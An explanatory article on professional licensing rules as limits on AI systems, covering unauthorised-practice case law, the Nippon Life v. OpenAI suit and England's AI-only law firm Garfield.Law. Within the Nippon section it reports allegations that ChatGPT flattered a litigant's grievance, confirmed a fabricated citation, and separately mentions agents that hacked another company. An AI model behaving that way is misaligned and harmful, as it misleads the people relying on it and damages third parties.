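# Professional licensing rules as limits on what AI agents may do

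## What does a professional licence reserve, and to whom?

A professional licence is the state's permission to do work that the law forbids to everyone else. Doctors and lawyers need one throughout the United States, as do engineers who offer their services to the public. People who give investment advice for a living usually have to register or hold a licence too. The states, more than the federal government, decide who may practise. The Supreme Court confirmed that power in *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889), when it upheld the state's requirement that physicians hold a licence. The usual case for such laws is that clients lack the knowledge they are paying for and can't easily judge the person selling it, so the state checks competence beforehand.

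Legislators wrote most of these rules for human practitioners, but regulators, litigants and AI companies now use them to define what chatbots and AI agents may not do. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over several steps and can act through tools, for example by filing a document or ordering a drug.

*Levels of Occupational Regulation* (National Governors Association, 2022) distinguishes three types of credential. A licence reserves both the title and the work for those who hold it. State certification reserves only the title, so anyone may do the job but only some may call themselves certified. Registration puts a practitioner's name on a list and requires no proof of training. A credential's name doesn't reliably show which type it is. For example, a "certified nurse aide" in a federally regulated nursing home can't do the job without the certificate, so the certificate is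 effectively a licence.

### Practice restrictions and title restrictions

In New York, a professional licence reserves both the practice of a profession and the use of its title. Section 6512 of the New York Education Law, *Unauthorized practice a crime*, is a practice restriction. An unauthorised person who "practices or offers to practice" a licensed profession commits a class E felony, whatever they call themselves. Section 6513, *Unauthorized use of a professional title a crime*, is a title restriction. Using a regulated title without authority is a class A misdemeanor, even if the person never sees a client. Lawyers call doing reserved work without a licence "unauthorised practice" and falsely claiming professional status "holding out".

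The two overlap, because section 6512 also covers anyone who "holds himself out as being able to practice", so a false claim can amount to the felony. California has a similar rule for lawyers. One section of its code makes it a misdemeanor to practise without authority or to advertise oneself as entitled to practise (Contra Costa County Bar Association, 2019).

Holding oneself out as a member of a profession is usually easier to prove than practising it unlawfully. Section 6452 of the California Business and Professions Code, which restricts who may use the title "paralegal", applies to any "advertisement, letterhead, business card or sign", and a prosecutor can show these to a judge. Proving unlawful practice requires first deciding what counts as practising, and the definitions are broad. Section 2052 of the same code covers anyone who, without a certificate, diagnoses, treats or prescribes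 for any "ailment, blemish, deformity, disease" or other condition of any person. Read on its own, that would include a neighbour who recommends a cream for a rash.

Under New York's section on the *Practice of a profession*, admission gives the licensee the right to do the work and to use the title. It also exposes the licensee to penalties for professional misconduct, including loss of the licence, which cannot apply to an unlicensed practitioner.

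### How a scope of practice is built

Few licences cover a whole field. Each has a scope of practice, which lists the acts it allows and the conditions and supervision they require. California's nurse practitioners, who are registered nurses with a graduate degree and further certification, are an example of how legislators define that scope. The state had more than 45,000 of them in October 2025, according to the California Board of Registered Nursing's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2026).

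These nurse practitioners all once worked under "standardized procedures". The nurse, a supervising physician and the facility's administration draw up these documents together to authorise acts that would otherwise be the practice of medicine. A 2020 statute added two categories of nurse practitioner who don't need them. One works in group settings alongside at least one physician, and the other may work alone. The board now issues a separate certificate for each category. The rest still need standardized procedures.

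The middle tier is the most instructive because section 2837.103 of the California Business and Professions Code (2024) specifies nearly all its terms. A nurse practitioner in this tier may order and interpret diagnostic procedures, establish a diagnosis and prescribe drugs, including controlled substances, but may certify a disability only after a physical examination. Permitted settings include clinics, most hospitals, medical group practices and hospices, but not correctional treatment centres or state hospitals. The nurse needs three years of full-time experience or 4,600 hours, and must carry liability insurance. The nurse must also tell every new patient that a nurse practitioner is not a physician, and refer patients elsewhere if a condition is beyond the nurse's education and training.

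Scope can also depend on the patient. Nurse practitioners certify in categories such as neonatal, family or psychiatric care, and the board's regulations had confined those in the middle tier to their own category. In February 2026 the board proposed to drop that limit, which the legislature had never required and which people in the field had told the board could keep patients from getting care. Limits like this change fairly often, and a board can change some of them without a new statute.

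A paralegal's permitted work depends almost entirely on an attorney's supervision. Under section 6450 of the California Business and Professions Code, a paralegal directed by an attorney may research the law, interview clients, and draft and analyse legal documents. The same section forbids a paralegal to give legal advice, to represent a client in court, or to select, explain or draft a legal document for anyone except the supervising attorney. A paralegal may therefore prepare a draft for that attorney but not the same draft directly for a client, and the text alone would not show which had happened.

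### What anyone may do without a licence

Definitions this wide would be unworkable without exemptions. The practice of law has the best-documented set. In 2002 a task force of the American Bar Association (ABA), the national lawyers' organisation, drafted a model definition. *Panacea or Quagmire?* (Riemer, 2003), by the general counsel of the Oregon State Bar, reprints and discusses it. Under the definition's comments, conduct counts as law practice only if it is meant to benefit another person, so people may represent themselves. It must also concern a specific person's circumstances, so publishing a self-help book is allowed. Non-lawyers may work under a lawyer's supervision.

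Clerical help is the least settled exemption. Washington State's rule, GR 24 of the Washington Courts, lists four kinds of legal work (advice for payment, legal documents, representation and negotiation) and then lists activities that are permitted "whether or not they constitute the practice of law", so a court need not decide whether filling in a form for somebody is legal work. One entry used to cover free help with a court's own protection-order forms. In June 2025 the Washington Supreme Court, in its order on *Proposed Amendments to GR 24* (2025), replaced that entry with a reference to the current protection-order statute, which now determines who may help. The exemption covers only protection-order cases, so someone helping with an eviction form would need a different one.

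### Information and advice

Most of these exemptions depend on the distinction between information, which is a general statement that anyone may publish, and advice, which is a recommendation fitted to one person's facts. Two New York cases show how the courts applied this distinction.

Norman Dacey's book *How to Avoid Probate!* contained 55 pages of text and 310 pages of forms. The New York County Lawyers' Association sought to punish the author, publishers and sellers for contempt. In *New York Lawyers' Assn. v. Dacey*, the New York Court of Appeals sided with Dacey by adopting a dissent from the court below, in which Justice Stevens had defined the essence of legal practice as "the representation and the advising of a particular person in a particular situation". A book sold to the public is not addressed to a particular person, even when a reader relies on it to solve his own problem.

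Six years after that dissent, the New York Appellate Division applied the test in *State v. Winder* (1973) to a layman who sold a "Divorce Yourself Kit" for $75 or $100. The trial judge had forbidden nearly all of the business. The appeal court lifted the bans on selling the kit, keeping an office to sell it from and meeting prospective buyers. It kept the ban on advising them, because the record showed that Winder had also talked buyers through problems in their own cases and helped prepare their papers. Part of the work was unlawful because he had fitted it to the buyer, though the subject and price were the same throughout.

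There are decent reasons for making individual facts the test. Stevens pointed to the relation of confidence and trust between lawyer and client. *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice*, by the law professor Claudia Haupt, describes professional advice as a personalised response drawn from generalised knowledge, and clients can't do the personalising themselves. Someone reading a book still has to judge whether the passage fits their situation. The test is also widespread. According to the Massachusetts Bar Association (2004), the ABA eventually recommended in 2003 that each jurisdiction adopt its own definition of law practice, based on applying legal principles to another person's circumstances. Training materials from the Supreme Court of Ohio list advice on a person's "specific circumstances" among the things its recent cases treat as law practice.

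The test is harder to apply to a conversation. A chatbot that states the time limit for suing on a debt is repeating what any handbook prints. If the user then types in the date of his last payment and the software replies that the debt has expired and that he should plead this in his answer, the reply looks much like Winder's counselling. An opinion piece summarised by CLEAR, an association of licensing regulators, in *Licensing questions when AI provides "professional advice"*, argues that the distinction becomes harder to maintain as AI systems evaluate individual circumstances and recommend actions. The definition still works well enough on a single reply, but a user can move the software from general information to advice on his own case with one sentence, without any change in the product.

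### Who enforces the rules

In New York, any person or organisation may file a complaint about unauthorised practice of a profession covered by the Education Law, such as medicine or engineering. The State Education Department investigates and, if it substantiates the complaint, asks the attorney general to prosecute. Under Article 130 of that law, the prosecutor needs to prove only a single prohibited act or a single holding out, not a course of conduct. The department can also issue a cease-and-desist order, impose civil penalties of up to $5,000 for each violation and order restitution, and the state can ask a court for an injunction. If each chatbot reply counted as a violation, a thousand replies could bring penalties of up to $5 million.

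Law has its own enforcers, which differ by state. The Oregon State Bar can investigate and seek injunctions itself. Washington's Practice of Law Board reviews complaints and refers those that allege public harm to other agencies, according to the Washington State Register's *WSR 25-02-017* (2025). In New York the attorney general can sue, and the organisers of a free advice scheme for debtors asked a court to protect them from that threat in *Upsolve, Inc. v. James* before any suit was brought. Private parties sometimes try to enforce the rules too, as the insurer Nippon Life recently did by suing OpenAI.

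Enforcement is also selective. Riemer reported a complaint among lawyers that bar associations pursue people who help with divorces and traffic tickets but leave banks and large corporations alone. He was a bar official, so he had no obvious motive to invent this complaint.

### Who practises when software does the work?

All of these remedies need a defendant, and the statutes describe the defendant as a "person" or "anyone". In California's medical practice law, section 2032 (2025) defines "person" to include corporations and other organisations, but allows only natural persons to hold a licence. Under section 2400, corporations and "other artificial legal entities" have no professional rights or powers. A company can therefore commit the offence but can't hold the licence that would make its conduct lawful. Software is neither a human being nor an organisation, so on this definition it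 can't commit the offence.

That leaves the people and companies that build, offer or use the software. Suppose a tenant types the facts of an eviction into a legal chatbot. One company built the underlying model (the developer), another put it into a product for tenants (the deployer), and the tenant files the document it produces. The tenant is exempt because he is acting for himself. The deployer looks most like Winder, since it offers a service that responds to one person's case. A developer that supplies only a general model can compare itself to Dacey's publisher, though the comparison weakens if it also runs the chatbot. If a lawyer uses the chatbot instead, the draft is supervised work. If a letting agent uses it to prepare papers for a landlord, the agent may be the one practising law, with the software as a tool. Pennsylvania's suit over a chatbot raises the same problem in medicine.

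New York punishes anyone who aids an unlicensed person to practise, and California's medical statute has a similar clause. These aiding-and-abetting clauses could reach a developer who supplies a deployer, but only if someone else committed the offence. If the software alone made the diagnosis, a defendant can argue that there was no offender to aid.

Scholars and regulators have made different proposals about who should bear the duty. Haupt would place it on the professional who uses the system, because the threat of discipline may change a doctor's conduct but is unlikely to change a model's. That approach requires a professional, and her article assumed that AI usually did not give advice on its own. She thought systems used without supervision should themselves need advance licensing. Consumer chatbots have since made unsupervised use common. The piece that CLEAR summarised rejects licensing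 the algorithm and would make the organisations that develop and deploy it responsible for testing, disclosure, human oversight, recordkeeping and foreseeable harm.

### Four tests of a checkable limit

A rule may forbid something to software on paper and still restrain nobody. A licensing boundary is a checkable limit on an AI system if it meets four conditions:

1. The limit exists in advance, in terms clear enough for a company to apply before it releases the product.
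2. An outsider can decide from records whether the system crossed it.
3. It binds a party whom a court or regulator can sanction.
4. The harmless or useful work that it wrongly blocks is a tolerable price.

Nebraska's guidance treats licensing as the most appropriate form of regulation only where, among other conditions, the scope can be "clearly and succinctly defined". Law meets this condition poorly. Across 57 American states, territories and possessions, Riemer found almost as many definitions of legal practice.

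An inspector can use documents to check some requirements of California's nurse practitioner statute, such as an insurance policy, a clinic's address or 4,600 hours of practice. The statute also requires nurses to refer patients whose conditions exceed their training, and checking this takes an expert's judgment about the particular patient at the time. A clean record doesn't guarantee skill either, because the statute requires the colleague who attests to the practice hours to verify only that they took place, not that the nurse is competent.

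The need for a party to sanction is where the word "person" causes trouble. A rule that names the deployer avoids most of it.

In December 2002 the Justice Department and the FTC, the federal consumer-protection and competition agency, objected that the ABA's draft definition was too broad and urged the ABA to narrow it substantially or reject it. They knew of no evidence presented to the ABA that competition from non-lawyers hurt consumers, but knew of substantial evidence that it helped them. Riemer, writing from the bar's side, conceded that strict application would stop much of the ordinary business of accountants, estate agents and bank trust officers, and that many more people had legal needs than legal aid and the market could serve.

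## When have American courts treated software as practising law?

American courts have treated software as practising law mainly when it made legal choices from a user's answers, and they have held the company behind it responsible. The few decisions concern form-filling products whose programmers had written the questions and clauses in advance. The first major case about a general chatbot, *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, was still undecided in October 2026.

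### From the blank form to the chosen clause

In *Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology* (1999), a Texas enforcement body asked a federal court to stop the sale of Quicken Family Lawyer, a home computer program with more than 100 legal forms. Users answered questions, and the program filled in blanks or added and deleted whole clauses. It could also suggest which estate-planning documents someone needed, based on details such as marital status and number of children. The packaging advertised documents tailored to the user's situation.

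Texas defined legal practice to include any service that required legal skill or knowledge. Parsons, the publisher, argued that practice also required a personal relationship with a client, roughly the argument that had protected Dacey's probate book in New York. Judge Barefoot Sanders disagreed, partly because a Texas appeal court had already ruled against the seller of a will-writing manual in *Fadia* (1992). He accepted that perhaps no single feature of the program amounted to practising law, but held that the product as a whole went beyond a form book with instructions. He also rejected a free-speech defence and banned sales in Texas. The ban lasted only months, because the legislature exempted software that carries a clear disclaimer and the appeal court then vacated the judgment.

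When a court judges a product "as a whole", the publisher has little guidance before release. Parsons couldn't have learned from the ruling which feature to remove.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, was more specific in *In re Reynoso* (2007). Jayson Reynoso paid to use a website called Ziinet, entered his debts, income and property, and received a completed set of bankruptcy papers. The operator, Frankfort Digital Services, had advertised its software as an expert system that knew the law. Federal law regulates non-lawyers who prepare bankruptcy papers for pay. Frankfort argued that it had only licensed a program that Reynoso used to prepare his own papers, but the court held that Frankfort had prepared them.

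The court then held that Frankfort had practised law under California's rules. Its software had decided which schedule each item belonged in, chosen the exemptions (the property a debtor may keep) and supplied legal citations. A typist who copies a debtor's answers into the boxes the debtor points to makes none of those decisions. The court also gave weight to the advertising. It confined the ruling to the facts before it, so *Reynoso* doesn't establish that all such software is unlawful.

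*Janson v. LegalZoom* (2011) drew the clearest distinction between blank forms and questionnaires, because LegalZoom sold both. Customers could download a blank form and complete it themselves, or they could answer a questionnaire in which earlier answers determined later questions, and LegalZoom's software would assemble the document from a template. Missouri customers sued over the questionnaire service. The Missouri Supreme Court had allowed the sale of divorce kits in 1978, provided the seller gave no personal advice. Judge Nanette Laughrey accepted that as a precedent for blank forms but thought the questionnaire was different, because the customer only answered questions and LegalZoom produced the document. She thought this was much like a lawyer interviewing a client and then drafting.

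LegalZoom's staff checked customers' answers for spelling and consistency and tidied the page layout. Laughrey counted that against the company's claim to be selling self-help, but she relied more on the employees who had written the branching program from Missouri law. She reasoned that a computer can't prepare a legal document unless a human has programmed it to apply legal principles to the customer's answers. She let most of the claim go to trial, excluding patent and trademark applications because federal law governs those. The parties settled before trial, so the court in *Janson* never issued a final judgment on whether LegalZoom had broken the law.

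A chatbot that drafts a motion makes the same kinds of choice as Ziinet and LegalZoom, and many more of them. But Laughrey's account of who makes those choices fits a chatbot less well. In her account, LegalZoom's programmers had selected Missouri rules and written them into the product. ChatGPT could draft a motion to reopen a settled lawsuit without anyone at OpenAI writing a rule on the subject, because the model learned from text. A court might still attribute the choices to OpenAI, because the company trained the model and decided what it would refuse. Or it might decide that practising law requires somebody to apply legal knowledge, and that nobody had done so.

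### Work that a machine could do

*Lola v. Skadden* (2015) was a dispute about overtime pay. David Lola, a licensed lawyer, had reviewed documents for the law firm Skadden at $25 an hour. Federal law denies overtime to lawyers who are practising law, so Lola argued that his work didn't count as practising law. He said he had searched documents for set terms, sorted the documents into categories others had chosen, and drawn black boxes over passages according to a protocol.

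The Second Circuit, the federal appeal court in New York, let the claim proceed. It applied the law of North Carolina, where Lola had worked, and read it to mean that practising law requires at least some independent legal judgment. By Lola's account, he had provided "services that a machine could have provided", and both sides had agreed at the hearing that such work wasn't legal practice.

Taken literally, that would shrink the practice of law each time software improved, and a chatbot could never practise law because anything it did would be something a machine could do. The decision doesn't support a rule that broad. The judges had keyword searches and redaction boxes in mind. They adopted a point the parties had conceded, at a stage when they had to read Lola's complaint in his favour, and the ruling isn't binding precedent. It better supports the narrower idea that mechanical sorting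 isn't legal work even when a lawyer does it.

### DoNotPay and the use of deception law

DoNotPay advertised its service as "The World's First Robot Lawyer" and employed no licensed lawyers. For $36 every two months, it offered customers demand letters, contracts, help with parking tickets and scripts to read in court. In January 2023 its chief executive, Joshua Browder, announced that the software would soon use an earpiece to tell someone in court what to say. He then postponed the plan, citing threats from state bar prosecutors.

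MillerKing, a six-lawyer Illinois firm, sued DoNotPay on behalf of every law firm in the country, alleging false advertising and unauthorised practice of law. In *MillerKing LLC v. DoNotPay Inc* (2023), the US District Court for the Southern District of Illinois did not decide whether DoNotPay had practised law. Federal courts hear only plaintiffs who have suffered a concrete injury, and the firm hadn't alleged any lost revenue or named any client who had heard of DoNotPay. On the unauthorised-practice claim, the judge found "no particularized harm to it whatsoever", according to Justia's *Judges Rules in Favor of Robot Lawyer DoNotPay*, but she allowed the firm to amend its complaint. LawNext's *In Case of Real Lawyers Against a Robot Lawyer* (2023) reported that a California suit also alleging unauthorised practice was still pending, and that DoNotPay was trying to move it to private arbitration.

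LegalForce, which ran a trademark website, accused LegalZoom of practising law without authorisation and of falsely comparing its services with lawyers'. *LegalForce RAPC Worldwide, P.C. v. LegalZoom.com, Inc* (Tushnet, 2018) reports that the court dismissed the false-advertising claims because LegalForce hadn't alleged any injury caused by the advertising. LegalForce had also said that it earned nothing from preparing trademark applications.

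An FTC case did change DoNotPay's conduct. In September 2024, the agency alleged that the company had promised the work of a human lawyer without testing whether its output was as good. The final order, in early 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000, notify past subscribers and stop claiming without evidence that its service performs like a real lawyer.

The FTC's order against DoNotPay works much like a title restriction. The FTC compared an advertisement with the company's test records without having to decide what the practice of law is, and an inspector could check compliance the same way. But the order restricts only what the company says about its software, so DoNotPay may still generate the same demand letter for the same customer if it describes the product honestly. The order was also a settlement, and no judge found that DoNotPay had practised law.

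### What Nippon Life says ChatGPT did

Graciela Dela Torre had disability insurance through her employer, Nippon Express USA. Nippon Life Insurance Company of America approved her claim for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow in 2019 and ended the benefits in November 2021. She sued, and in January 2024 she settled, releasing all claims connected with the policy in return for a payment. The court dismissed the case with prejudice, so she couldn't bring it again.

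A year later she wrote to her lawyer that she wanted to challenge the settlement. He replied on 7 January 2025 that she had signed a release and the case couldn't be reopened. In its complaint against OpenAI, Nippon Life (2026) alleges that she uploaded this reply to ChatGPT and asked whether she was being "gaslighted". ChatGPT allegedly said she was, and she dismissed her lawyers. ChatGPT then allegedly proposed grounds for reopening the case, including that her former lawyer had pressured her into signing a blank signature page, and drafted the motion she filed.

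The judge refused that motion on 13 February 2025, holding that "second thoughts" were no reason to reopen the lawsuit and that the settlement was enforceable. By then she had also filed a subpoena and more motions. The day before the ruling, she had started a second lawsuit against two other companies, and in March she added Nippon Life as a defendant. According to Nippon Life, by March 2026 she had filed 44 motions and similar papers in the second case, along with 14 requests for judicial notice, in which a party asks the court to accept a fact without proof.

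One of those requests cited *Carr v. Gateway* as a federal decision refusing to send an employee-benefits dispute to arbitration. Nippon's lawyers found unrelated cases at that citation. When they asked ChatGPT about *Carr*, it confirmed the false citation and summarised the supposed ruling. The Illinois Supreme Court decided a real arbitration case of that name in 2011, which the software may have garbled.

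Nippon infers from the filings' phrasing and layout, including a scales-of-justice icon beside certain headings, that ChatGPT wrote them. Dela Torre had told the court that ChatGPT was a tool for people like her. OpenAI's chat logs, if it still has them, would be much better evidence of which ideas came from her and which came from ChatGPT.

The judges in her cases have ruled on her motions and her settlement, but none has found that ChatGPT advised her, let alone practised law. Commentators sometimes present allegations as court findings. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* describes dozens of motions that "courts found" to have no legitimate purpose, but that description is Nippon's own, from its complaint.

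### The three claims and the missing statute

Nippon Life sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago on 4 March 2026. It accuses OpenAI of tortious interference, here meaning inducing Dela Torre to break the settlement. It also accuses OpenAI of aiding her abuse of process (using court procedure for an improper end, in this case revenge) and of practising law without a licence. Nippon Life wants $300,000 for its legal costs, $10 million in punitive damages and a declaration that OpenAI broke the licensing statute. It also wants court orders barring OpenAI from continuing to help Dela Torre and from practising law in Illinois.

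That last order would be hard to obey. The Illinois Courts' *How the ARDC tackles the Unauthorized Practice of Law* (2017) quotes the state's definition of legal practice, which covers any advice or service that needs "any degree of legal knowledge or skill" and so might include explaining a parking notice. Under an injunction in those terms, OpenAI would have to work out which answers to withhold from every user in Illinois.

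The licensing claim rests on the Illinois Attorney Act, under which "no person" may practise law without a licence and a breach is treated as contempt of court. A second Illinois statute, the Corporation Practice of Law Prohibition Act of 1917, forbids corporations to provide legal services. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, calls the 1917 Act the obvious fit for a company whose chatbot allegedly gives legal advice, and notes that Nippon didn't plead it. The firm that sued DoNotPay had pleaded both statutes.

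The omission gives OpenAI more room to argue about the word "person", but it probably won't defeat Nippon's claim. The state's definition expressly includes a "firm or corporation", and Illinois judges have let a claim under the Attorney Act go forward against a company that ran a website. Nippon is suing two OpenAI companies, both of which are legal persons. Its complaint makes this less clear by also pleading that ChatGPT passed the bar exam but never joined the Illinois bar.

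### Tool, product or adviser

OpenAI asked the court on 15 May 2026 to dismiss the case. It wrote that the chatbot isn't a person and "neither has nor uses any degree of legal knowledge or skill", as quoted in RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. The wording closely follows the Illinois definition. OpenAI argues that a program predicting likely words has no legal knowledge to use. Mealey's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI also argues such a program can't have the knowledge that tortious interference requires. OpenAI describes Dela Torre as a woman who used a research aid while representing herself, as the law allows.

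Houston Harbaugh's *When the Chatbot Reopens a Closed File*, a newsletter by a law firm that acts for insurers, lists the motion's other arguments, which don't concern AI. Illinois doesn't allow interference claims based on conduct in an earlier lawsuit, and a litigation privilege protects what people file in court. Asking a judge to set aside a release doesn't breach the release. Abuse of process requires the misuse of something like an arrest or a seizure, and filing many motions isn't enough. Any of these arguments could defeat a claim without the judge addressing chatbots.

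In its response of 3 July, Nippon argued that calling ChatGPT a tool doesn't excuse OpenAI, because a manufacturer is responsible for its tool. It relied on *MDY v. Blizzard*, a Ninth Circuit case about a program that played the video game World of Warcraft automatically, in breach of the game's terms. The comparison is loose, because automated play was that program's whole purpose, while drafting motions is one of many things ChatGPT does. The appeal court in *MDY* also sent the interference claim back for trial without finding the seller liable on it.

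Nippon Life has two theories of intent, one of which concerns OpenAI itself. Nippon alleges that the company designed ChatGPT to keep users engaged, that it monitors their chats, and that it therefore knew of the settlement and encouraged the breach to keep Dela Torre talking. These facts are weak evidence of intent. A company can want to hold users' attention without wanting to break a particular contract, and if OpenAI knows whatever anyone types into ChatGPT, it knows of an enormous number of contracts that it has never considered.

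The other theory concerns the model's own intent. Kalish reports that Nippon cited legal scholars at Stanford who find that AI agents behave in ways the law usually associates with intent, such as persisting and changing strategy without human correction. OpenAI replied that persistence isn't enough and that the question is whether the AI desired the outcome. Nippon then filed OpenAI's own report on an incident in which a swarm of its AI agents hacked another company. OpenAI had described those agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal, which is hard to reconcile with calling its models word predictors. But those agents were pursuing a task over many steps, while Dela Torre was asking a chatbot for drafts. The incident shows that some AI systems pursue goals, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT set out to break her settlement.

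Kalish accuses OpenAI of inconsistency for praising ChatGPT as a way to widen access to justice while denying that it can give legal advice. This criticism isn't quite fair as a point about intent, because a tool can be very useful without intending anything, but it works better as a point about the licensing claim. The Illinois definition covers services that require legal knowledge or skill, and drafting a motion to reopen a federal case does. *Reynoso* also helps Nippon, because the Ninth Circuit looked at what the software did for the debtor and held the operator responsible, without asking whether Ziinet understood bankruptcy.

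Some commentators have compared ChatGPT to a human helper. Kalish thinks a friend who gave Dela Torre the same help would plainly have broken the law. Pierga (2026), in *GPT, Esquire*, reaches a similar view using *Togstad*, a Minnesota case on when a lawyer takes on a client, because ChatGPT assessed Dela Torre's own circumstances and helped draft her papers. That comparison assumes Nippon's account of the chats is accurate. It also leaves open whether OpenAI should count as the friend or as the publisher of a very elaborate form book.

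### Can the other side's insurer use a rule meant for clients?

Licensing rules for lawyers exist mainly to protect the person who takes the advice. Kalish quotes an 1841 Illinois judgment that explained the Attorney Act as a protection against "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". If ChatGPT was such a pretender, Dela Torre was the person it misled, but she isn't suing OpenAI. According to Houston Harbaugh, she filed a notice in the case in July 2026, complaining that Nippon portrayed her as a vengeful litigant in one courtroom and as an "induced victim" in another.

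She had a point. To prove abuse of process, Nippon must show that she acted from an ulterior motive of her own, and to prove interference, it must show that OpenAI induced her to act. Both could be true, because a chatbot might encourage someone who is already angry. But by Nippon's own dates, she told her lawyer on 3 January 2025 that she wanted to reopen the settlement, four days before ChatGPT allegedly began helping her. Nippon has a stronger argument that she couldn't have filed so much without the software.

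OpenAI argues that Nippon, an insurer, can't sue for unauthorised practice in Illinois because only licensed lawyers may do so. The main authority for this is *Richard F. Mallen & Associates, Ltd. v. Myinjuryclaim.com Corp* (2002), a case about a website that charged injured motorists up to $500 for a personalised demand letter and an opinion on their settlement offers. Justice Hartman held that lawyers and law firms could sue the site because a licence is a valuable right and unlicensed practice infringes it. He didn't say that nobody else could sue, but an insurer has no law licence to protect. Nippon also cites the case, to argue that a company is responsible for its website, but the judges decided only who could sue, not whether the site practised law.

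Nippon can still use some of Hartman's reasoning. He wrote that unlicensed advice was likely to harm the judicial system as well as the public, and an opponent who pays to answer dozens of baseless motions suffers part of that harm. But the plaintiffs before Hartman wanted an injunction, and the Attorney Act's civil penalty of up to $5,000 goes to a legal-aid foundation. Nippon's claim for $300,000 therefore depends mainly on the two torts, where it must deal with intent and the litigation privilege.

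Statutes differ in who can enforce these rules. Missouri's lets customers recover three times what they paid an unlicensed provider, which gave LegalZoom's customers a reason to sue. The federal law applied in *Reynoso* lets a bankruptcy trustee or a creditor, as well as the debtor, go to court over an unlawful preparer, though the main compensation goes to the debtor.

In Illinois, each private plaintiff who has come forward has lacked either a demonstrable loss or a clear right to sue. The law firm that sued DoNotPay belonged to the class allowed to sue under Hartman, but it could not show a federal court any loss. Nippon has a $300,000 loss but may have no right to sue under the Attorney Act. The state's Attorney Registration and Disciplinary Commission can act without either, and its 2016 docket included 113 investigations of unauthorised practice. But the Illinois Courts explained that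 it doesn't typically act in "fringe cases", and chatbots will remain fringe cases until somebody wins a ruling.

Briefing on OpenAI's motion ended in July. *OpenAI Says Law, Privilege Bar Insurer's Pro Se Legal Advice Suit* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the company argued that month that an insurer with complaints about a litigant should pursue the litigant. Judge Kness had already paused the motion while the court considered whether to reassign the case alongside Dela Torre's own. The suit was still pending on 9 October 2026. If the court agrees with OpenAI about who may sue, it can dismiss the licensing claim without deciding whether ChatGPT practised law.

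## Are short lists of reserved legal acts easier to check?

A short list of reserved acts is usually easier to check than a definition of law practice, because acts such as filing a claim or addressing a judge leave a record with the court. England and Wales have such a list, and it doesn't include general legal advice. Most American states reserve advice too, so anyone may sell legal advice in London, but doing so without a licence in Atlanta could be unauthorised practice.

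The American definitions also differ. *Modernizing Unauthorized Practice of Law Regulations to Embrace AI-Driven Solutions* (2025), from the National Center for State Courts, compares several. Georgia forbids anyone but a licensed attorney to furnish "legal services or advice", and the ban expressly covers corporations. California's legislature has never defined law practice, so judges have to define it. Alaska's rule is far narrower. A person breaks it only by claiming to be an attorney and then either representing someone before a court or tribunal or, for pay, giving advice or preparing documents that affect someone's legal rights. In theory, an unlicensed person in Alaska could therefore sell legal advice as long as they didn't claim to be an attorney.

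### England's six reserved activities

Section 12 of the *Legal Services Act 2007* reserves six activities:

- appearing before and addressing a court (a "right of audience")
- conducting litigation
- preparing certain documents about property or court proceedings ("reserved instrument activities")
- preparing probate papers
- notarial work
- administering oaths

Only authorised or exempt people and firms may carry on reserved legal activities, according to the Legal Services Board's *Reserved legal activities*. It is a crime to carry them on without being entitled to, or to pretend to be entitled.

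The *Legal Services Act 2007* also defines a wider category of "legal activity", which includes legal advice. According to the government's explanatory notes, a minister, the Lord Chancellor, may add to the reserved list by order, but the Act doesn't necessarily regulate everything in the wider category. An unqualified person may therefore charge for advice on a lease or a dismissal, or write a client's will. Separate laws cover a few kinds of advice, such as immigration advice.

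Under these rules, much of what Nippon Life alleges ChatGPT did would need no licence. Telling Graciela Dela Torre that she could reopen her settlement is advice, which is not reserved. Drafting the motion might need a licence, because reserved instruments include some court documents when the drafter works for reward.

### Garfield.Law

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates most English law firms, authorised its first purely AI-based firm, Garfield.Law, in 2025. It helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. The firm needed a licence because it takes claims through the courts for clients, which an unlicensed chatbot company may not do.

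The SRA said when it announced the decision that Garfield takes a step only after the client has approved it. Garfield also can't propose case law, because language models are prone to invent it. The firm had to show how it would check the quality of its work, protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest, and it planned closer oversight of claims during the launch. An inspector could use the system's logs and output to verify that clients approved each step and that the system proposed no case law. Judging whether the quality checks are good enough takes more expertise.

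Named solicitors are accountable for everything the system produces and for anything that goes wrong, and the firm must carry insurance. The SRA's *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)* lists Young as head of both legal practice and finance. It also shows that the firm's licence covers all the reserved activities except notarial work, five of the six, although its first product needed far less. The firm holds the licence, and the SRA limited the software through the firm's procedures.

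Garfield was a start-up with five employees when the Law Gazette reported on its authorisation, and it was considering small housing-disrepair claims as its next market. The SRA has since authorised another AI firm, LawFairy, which the International Bar Association's *Future of law* discusses alongside Garfield. The second authorisation suggests the regulator saw no reason to abandon the model, but it is little evidence of whether Garfield's customers recover more money than they would have on their own.

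### Who conducts a case that somebody else runs?

Shortly after Garfield opened, an English judge cast doubt on how much work solicitors could delegate. In *Mazur v. Charles Russell Speechlys* (2025), the High Court held that an unauthorised employee could support a solicitor in conducting litigation but couldn't conduct it, even under the solicitor's supervision. On this reading, employees who ran cases day to day were committing a crime unless they could show that they hadn't known they were breaking the law.

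The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling on 31 March 2026 in *CILEX and others v. Mazur and others* (2026). According to the court's summary, the "conduct of litigation" in the statutory phrase "carry on the conduct of litigation" means the tasks, and to "carry on" means to direct and control them and take responsibility for them. A solicitor who delegates the tasks to an employee but keeps control and responsibility is the one carrying on the litigation, so the employee commits no offence. Solicitors had worked this way since at least the 1880s, and the court found that Parliament hadn't meant to stop them.

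How closely the solicitor must supervise depends on the work. The solicitor must approve some steps beforehand. For routine matters, it may be enough to meet the employee regularly and check a sample of their work. The court left the details to regulators.

The judges were considering human employees, but their reasoning applies quite well to an AI agent working under a solicitor. If an unqualified assistant may serve documents on a solicitor's behalf, it is hard to see why software may not. But sampling is a weaker safeguard for software. A solicitor who reads 20 files at random will probably notice a mistake that the agent makes in every case, but has only about a 4% chance of seeing one that occurs in one case in 500. Garfield's rule that the client must approve each step is stricter, although a client who is owed £3,000 may not recognise a legal mistake.

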